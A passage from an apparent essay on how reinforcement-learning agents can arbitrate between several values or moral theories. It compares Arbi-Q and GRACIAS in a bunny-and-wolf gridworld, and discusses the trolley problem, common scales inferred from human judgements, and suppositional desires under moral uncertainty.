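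Recent work on training language and image models also often uses adaptive weights, but these usually change with the stage of training rather than with the situation. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts the weights on accuracy, clarity and conciseness as a language model learns, and reports better trade-offs than with fixed weights. *SAW* (2026) bases each weight on how much a reward varies within the current batch of answers, and *APEX* (2026) adapts weights for image generation because some objectives stop improving sooner than others. These methods are designed to improve several objectives at once, not to determine how much each objective should count.

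### The trade-off inside the arbitrator's reward

If an arbitrator has its own reward, someone must decide how the values trade off before training starts. Compared with an uneventful step, LiveLongProsper gives 0.5 more for finding food and 0.5 less for meeting the wolf, so the designer has decided that one meal makes up for one fatal encounter. Leaving later consequences aside, the bunny should therefore enter a square whenever it is more likely to find food there than the wolf.

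In the trolley problem, the arbitrator's reward would have to specify how many people must be in danger before the agent may harm a bystander. A designer who is uncertain between moral theories does not know that number. With it, the designer could train an ordinary agent on the same reward, and the results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that this agent would behave about as well as one with an arbitrator.

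Neither method uses credences, either. The arbitrator learns which theories to follow from its reward alone, so giving a theory 90% credence instead of 10% doesn't increase its influence unless the designer includes credences in that reward.

Simpkins and Isbell consider the extra reward a small burden, because a rough overall score may be easier to write than several rewards with matching scales. They suggest thinking of the score in a video game, or asking why the agent has its goals. The bunny, for example, eats food and avoids the wolf in order to live longer. They concede that how to write such a reward is not obvious and needs more research.

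This reply is convincing for a robot with a clear job, though a programmer who adds a part for finding a mate must also revise LiveLongProsper. Otherwise, the arbitrator will follow the new part only when doing so happens to help with food or safety. The reply is much weaker for moral theories. Asking why lying is wrong does not reveal a shared purpose behind utilitarianism and deontology, because their supporters disagree about the answer.

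### Inferring a common scale from human judgements

To set the trade-off, Ecoffet and Lehman instead suggest asking people what an agent should do under moral uncertainty in various situations, then finding the common scale that best explains their answers.

In the trolley problem, for example, the credence-weighted sum favours switching when C(X − 1) > (1 − C)k, where k is the deontological penalty. Suppose people judge that an agent with equal credences should switch only if there are more than four people on the track. Then k must be 3, and an agent with only 0.2 credence in utilitarianism should switch if X is above 13. If people instead put this second threshold at 8, k would have to be 1.75, so no single value of k fits both judgements.

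Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, proves when a common scale exists for theories about which outcomes are better. The theorem assumes that each theory's ranking and the overall ranking under uncertainty obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the overall ranking respects agreement among the theories. The overall ranking then determines how the theories' units compare, in an essentially unique way.

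Real judgements may not be so consistent. Someone who always follows the most credible theory would switch at any credence above 0.5, whatever X is, and no value of k fits this pattern. Different people's judgements may also imply different scales. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) considers experts who see the same features but give them different private weights. If the people consulted about moral cases differ in this way, the designer again has to either choose one person's scale or combine the scales by a vote.

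Tarsney argues that theories with enough principles in common can often be compared precisely. Human judgements would then be needed only to compare groups of such theories with each other.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes a different source for the common scale. The paper's example is a lottery winner who could give money to a malaria charity or to family. The charity scores 1,000 and family scores 10 on a utilitarian view held with 40% credence, while the charity scores 40 and family scores 60 on a family-centred view held with 60% credence. The expected scores are 424 for the charity and 40 for family, so the less credible view determines the choice.

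Makins would ask the winner how much they would want each option if a given theory were true. The answers all measure one person's desires, so they share a scale even if the theories do not. The winner can also answer for theories that have no numbers, such as a plain ban on lying. If the winner would prefer the charity under the first view as strongly as they would prefer family under the second, the family gets the money.

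These desires serve the same function as the arbitrator's reward. Makins is writing about people, who may reasonably balance morality against their own interests. For an artificial agent, the desires would presumably have to come from its designer or users, whose self-interest could then affect how much a moral theory counts.

### Stakes, exaggeration and irrelevant alternatives

Both methods respond to how much is at stake for the arbitrator's own reward. AvoidWolf gains influence near the wolf because the arbitrator's reward, LiveLongProsper, falls when the bunny dies. If that reward counted only the number of people harmed, a deontological objection to causing harm would have influence only where following it also reduced that number, however serious the wrong was under deontology.

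Inflating a value's rewards does not increase its influence in Arbi-Q. In GRACIAS, the arbitrator can cancel the change only by relearning its weights. With equal weights, the bunny goes north. If someone then multiplies AvoidWolf's rewards by ten, the bunny goes west until the weights adjust. A designer who wants to favour one value would do better to change the arbitrator's reward.

In Arbi-Q, a value can do better by proposing an action other than the one with its highest Q-value. For example, when FindFood proposes east, its highest-valued action, the arbitrator chooses AvoidWolf's proposal of west, and FindFood gets −0.19. If FindFood proposed north instead, the arbitrator would accept, FindFood would get 0.305, and LiveLongProsper would also be higher. The values do not learn to do this, because each always proposes the action with its highest Q-value.

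The same example shows that Arbi-Q is sensitive to irrelevant alternatives. When a wall blocks the way east, FindFood proposes north and the bunny goes north. Removing the wall makes FindFood propose east instead, and the bunny then goes west. Arrow's theorem shows only that no rule can have all the properties together. It does not support Simpkins and Isbell's claim that without non-dictatorship, "by Arrow's theorem, other properties will still hold", because giving up one property does not guarantee the rest.

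GRACIAS avoids this reversal because the right weights select north with or without the wall, but it can fail in other cases. Suppose action A scores 0.4 for both of two values, B scores 1 and 0, and the arbitrator's reward ranks A above B. Any weight above 0.6 on the second value selects A. If a third action, C, scores 0 and 1 and the arbitrator's reward ranks it last, adding C leaves no weights that select A, so the arbitrator's best available choice is B.
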